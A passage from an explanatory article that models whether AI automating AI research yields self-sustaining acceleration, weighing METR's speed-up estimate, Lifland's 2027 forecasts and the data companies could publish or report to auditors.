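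The estimate depends on METR's guess, so it has the same uncertainty and adds no separate evidence about the cause. If it is right, though, AI contributes more than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues would suggest. If labour again has a weight of one third in research effort and λ is 0.6, a fourfold gain in labour productivity would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Making progress 1.7 times as fast would require a 14-fold gain. Either AI helps in ways that this formula leaves out, for instance by choosing better experiments, or its contribution has grown a great deal since the April survey, or METR's guess is too high.

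Even a true speed-up of 1.7 would not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate for a given research effort. So if AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast but then stops getting more useful, the growth rate returns to its old level once A has risen by 70 percent. For growth to keep accelerating on fixed inputs, AI's contribution has to rise faster than the difficulty of research. Anthropic's staff and computing power have not stayed fixed, and their continued growth could hide such a slowdown.

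Lifland and colleagues also infer that each recent ECI point has brought a larger proportional gain in AI's usefulness for research than earlier points did. This inference is more relevant to the test and would mean that u is rising. If the increase continues in a straight line, they calculate that by July or December 2027 a company would prefer AI to a team of the world's best human researchers working without it. The date depends on how useful they assume AI was a year ago.

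Everyone in Lifland's group now expects such a system in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Only some of their methods require further feedback. One of the simplest extends the recent pace of progress without additional acceleration and still gives a date in 2027. A correct forecast would therefore not by itself show that the feedback loop had crossed the threshold.

### What companies could publish

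AI companies already have, or could easily collect, many of the missing numbers. The table matches the three factors with the main requests from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Factor | Data that would help to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | Training computing power for each model since 2024; yearly spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers; an index of the prices of these inputs |
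| Response of research effort to capability, u | The share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers; the share of technical advances that AI produced; trials in which randomly chosen researchers get a more capable model |
| Response of capability to efficiency, v | Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training; computing power used after pretraining |

Staff numbers would be more useful if companies separated researchers from engineers and senior from junior employees, and if the numbers covered the same period as the efficiency data. Tadepalli's estimate, for instance, divides efficiency growth between April 2024 and November 2025 by staff growth since late 2022, so a change in either rate between the two periods would bias the result.

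Companies could also find out whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back AI researchers. The best method would be to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or surveying research managers. A manager would estimate how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If either change alone would help little but both together would help a lot, labour and computing power are hard to substitute for each other.

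Voluntary publication puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss data give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and Anthropic redacted METR's assessment for a similar reason. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests that policymakers consider requiring standardised reports to governments and outside auditors, which could include how research spending is divided and what fraction of research contributions comes from AI. Auditors who saw the confidential figures could then run Cunningham and colleagues' test and publish only the result.
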